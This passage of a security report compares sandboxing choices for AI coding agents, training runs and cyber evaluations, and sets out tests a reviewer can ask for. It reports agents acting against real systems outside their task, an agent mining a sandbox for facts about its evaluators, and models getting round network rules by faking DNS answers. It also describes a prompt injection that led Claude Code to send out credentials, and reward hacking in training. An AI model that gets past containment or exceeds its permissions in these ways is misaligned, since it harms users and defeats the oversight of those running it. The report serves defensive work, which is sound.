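Anthropic instead chose a lightweight sandbox for its coding tool, Claude Code. The sandbox, described in *How we contain Claude across products*, uses the laptop's own kernel. It lets the agent read files, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic built a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a similar product for office workers, because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. Developers can, but Anthropic's data suggest that they often don't look closely, since users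 approved about 93% of permission requests. The sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defenses by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect. Blocking the network and hiding the credentials would have stopped the theft, and neither requires a virtual machine. The lighter sandbox is therefore a reasonable choice if the developer hides credentials from it and works only on trusted repositories.

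A virtual machine does not fix an overly permissive network rule either. The network rules for Cowork's virtual machine had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's fix checks which account a request uses as well as where it goes.

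### A service that runs many customers' code

When any customer may be hostile and each one's data sits near the others', a sensible choice is to run each session in its own microVM, on physical machines that the operator can patch within days, and to keep network controls and credentials outside the guest.

Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that its chat service, claude.ai, runs for users, and deletes the files after each session. gVisor is also a defensible choice, and probably the better one for an operator who has to rent virtual machines. Running microVMs inside rented virtual machines requires nested virtualization, which exposed hosts to Januscape.

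### Reinforcement learning with thousands of short runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores the results. Training reinforces any behavior that earns a high score, including cheating. If one run can read another's answers or change the scoring program, the model may learn to do that instead of the task. Each run therefore needs a new sandbox, and the scoring program should run outside it.

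For ordinary coding tasks, gVisor without a network is a good choice if the host holds nothing else of value. The operator knows the tasks in advance and can preinstall the packages they need, so the tasks can run without a network. Tencent trains coding agents in gVisor on a very large scale. According to Cloud Native Now, Ray, a system for spreading computing work across machines, has an experimental sandbox feature that also uses gVisor.

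The operator should switch to microVMs, as OpenAI has done for its research workloads, if the tasks involve hacking or the model can find new exploits. If a training step starts 4,000 runs on 40 hosts, Firecracker can create each host's 100 microVMs in under a second, but at 2 GiB each, they need 200 GiB of memory per host.

### A cyber capability evaluation

An operator who asks a model to attack targets, often with its safeguards off, should expect it to attack the sandbox too. The safest choice is dedicated hardware with no route to the internet and a new microVM for each run, with the tools and simulated targets loaded in advance. Dinaburg also recommends limiting how long an agent can work.

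The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise considers a disconnected environment with downloaded tools the most robust option for particularly risky work, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC's strictest network level also requires a locally hosted model, which outside testers of commercial models usually cannot get. They can instead run the agent program outside the sandbox and send only its commands in, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model's provider.

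Two cases from 2026 show why network access matters. Agents did not need to escape from a sandbox to reach real systems, because they already had internet access. AISI deliberately gave internet access to seven models running in virtual machines, and in a small number of the 122 runs, agents used it to act against real systems outside their task. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Cloud Native Now. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connected. The models had been told that they were offline, so at first they took the real systems for part of the exercise.

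If a test cannot work without live websites, the operator needs a proxy that allows only listed destinations, a person to approve exceptions, and someone watching the run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident. It resumed most evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering the design of the tests.

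### When the code needs a GPU

GPU access weakens some of the separation that gVisor and microVMs provide. gVisor passes many GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel, so a flaw in that driver can expose the host.

A virtual machine can instead control a whole GPU directly and run the driver in its own kernel. Firecracker was not designed for this, so operators usually use QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor. As on seL4, they must also trust the GPU's firmware and the IOMMU. A machine with eight GPUs can run only eight such sandboxes at a time, unless tenants share GPUs.

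Most agent-written code needs no GPU, so it can run on different machines from the model. The UK's NCSC advises keeping the agent's execution, its supporting services and the model on separate infrastructure where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The operator can send any jobs that need a GPU to a separate group of machines, with one tenant per GPU and a reset between tenants.

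### Where the guidance disagrees

Anthropic's deployment guide rates four options:

| Option | Isolation | Slowdown | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lightweight sandbox | Good, with secure defaults | Very low | Low |
| Containers | Depends on the setup | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | Excellent, if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machines | Excellent, if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

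The lightweight sandbox and containers both share the host's kernel, so the difference between their ratings comes from their defaults rather than their protection against kernel flaws. Anthropic rates gVisor and virtual machines equally and warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure. NVIDIA's guidance recommends virtualization. Docker recommends microVMs for autonomous agents that need to build images and start containers, and ordinary containers for simpler packaging.

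The UK's NCSC published interim advice in August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance. The agency says agents should always run in a sandbox, and it describes four levels of compute isolation, from none to dedicated hardware. Organizations choose a level after deciding how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they accept. This suits varied workloads better than a single minimum, but an organization that underestimates its agent may choose too low a level.

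Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project, also leaves the choice of isolation to the operator. It provides a standard way to request a sandbox, along with templates and pools of sandboxes started in advance. The operator can set gVisor or Kata Containers as the runtime. Otherwise, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually runc, so a "Sandbox" may be an ordinary container.

Vendors also disagree about human approval. NVIDIA wants a person to approve every action that would break an isolation rule, each time. Docker argues that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, and Anthropic's 93% figure suggests that people stop reading the requests. Approval is most useful for rare events, such as a connection to a new destination, after the sandbox has blocked or allowed the routine ones.

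### What a reviewer can test

A reviewer can ask for five tests before the sandbox goes into use.

| Test | Evidence to request | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every service, folder and credential that code inside can reach, compared with what the task needs | That the permitted services have no flaws |
| Patch age | The age of the oldest missing fix in the running host kernel, virtual machine monitor, runtime and network gateway | That nobody knows of an unpatched flaw |
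| Layer failure | What a tester can reach after taking control of each layer in turn | That one flaw cannot defeat two layers |
| Shutdown | The time from the order to stop until the last connection closes | That someone will notice an incident in time |
| Agent attack | Full records of capable models trying to get out | That a newer model or more attempts would fail |

The inventory has to be taken from inside the sandbox, because configuration files show only what the operator meant to allow. It should cover the files where developers often leave secrets, such as `.env`, `.npmrc` and `~/.kube/config`. Even read-only access to a project folder can expose these.

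An agent can help find problems a checklist misses. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an open-source agent, OpenClaw, explored one of the institute's sandboxes. The agent identified AISI from network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. A single request to an internal service returned more than 1,000 names of customized models, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of AISI's research. The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same information.

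To assess patch age, the reviewer should check the version of the running kernel, since an installed update may not take effect until the host restarts. The reviewer also needs to compare the host's software with the developers' current versions, because a list of known vulnerabilities would have missed two of the fixes that Dinaburg's host lacked.

The layer test starts with one defense already broken. In separate runs, the operator gives a tester root in the guest, an account with the virtual machine monitor's rights, administrator access to the package mirror, or a stolen credential, and the tester records what else they can reach. The operator should also switch off the network gateway and confirm that traffic stops. Anthropic found that standard parts such as gVisor and virtual machine software held up while its own additions failed, so custom proxies and startup code deserve the most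 attention. Three reported flaws in Claude Code let a downloaded project run code before the user agreed to trust it.

The UK's NCSC says operators shutting down an agent may need to cut the network and the connection to the model, as well as end the agent's process. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends testing emergency shutdown in advance and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

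Tests in which agents attack a sandbox should run inside a second, outer sandbox, on separate hardware without real data, because the attacks may succeed. The models should get large budgets and hints about likely weaknesses, and the test should count data theft as well as escape. *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, tested its Firecracker sandbox with nine leading models. No model escaped to the host, but four got around the network restrictions in 11 of 54 runs. They faked DNS answers and used addresses that approved websites shared with other sites. Perplexity changed its gateway to check that the requested hostname matches the address.

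If all 54 runs also tested the virtual machine, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 7% despite the lack of escapes, by the method Marchand and colleagues use. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,800 runs without an escape. Even that result would apply only to the models, software and settings tested, so the operator has to repeat the test after adding a service or switching to a more capable model.
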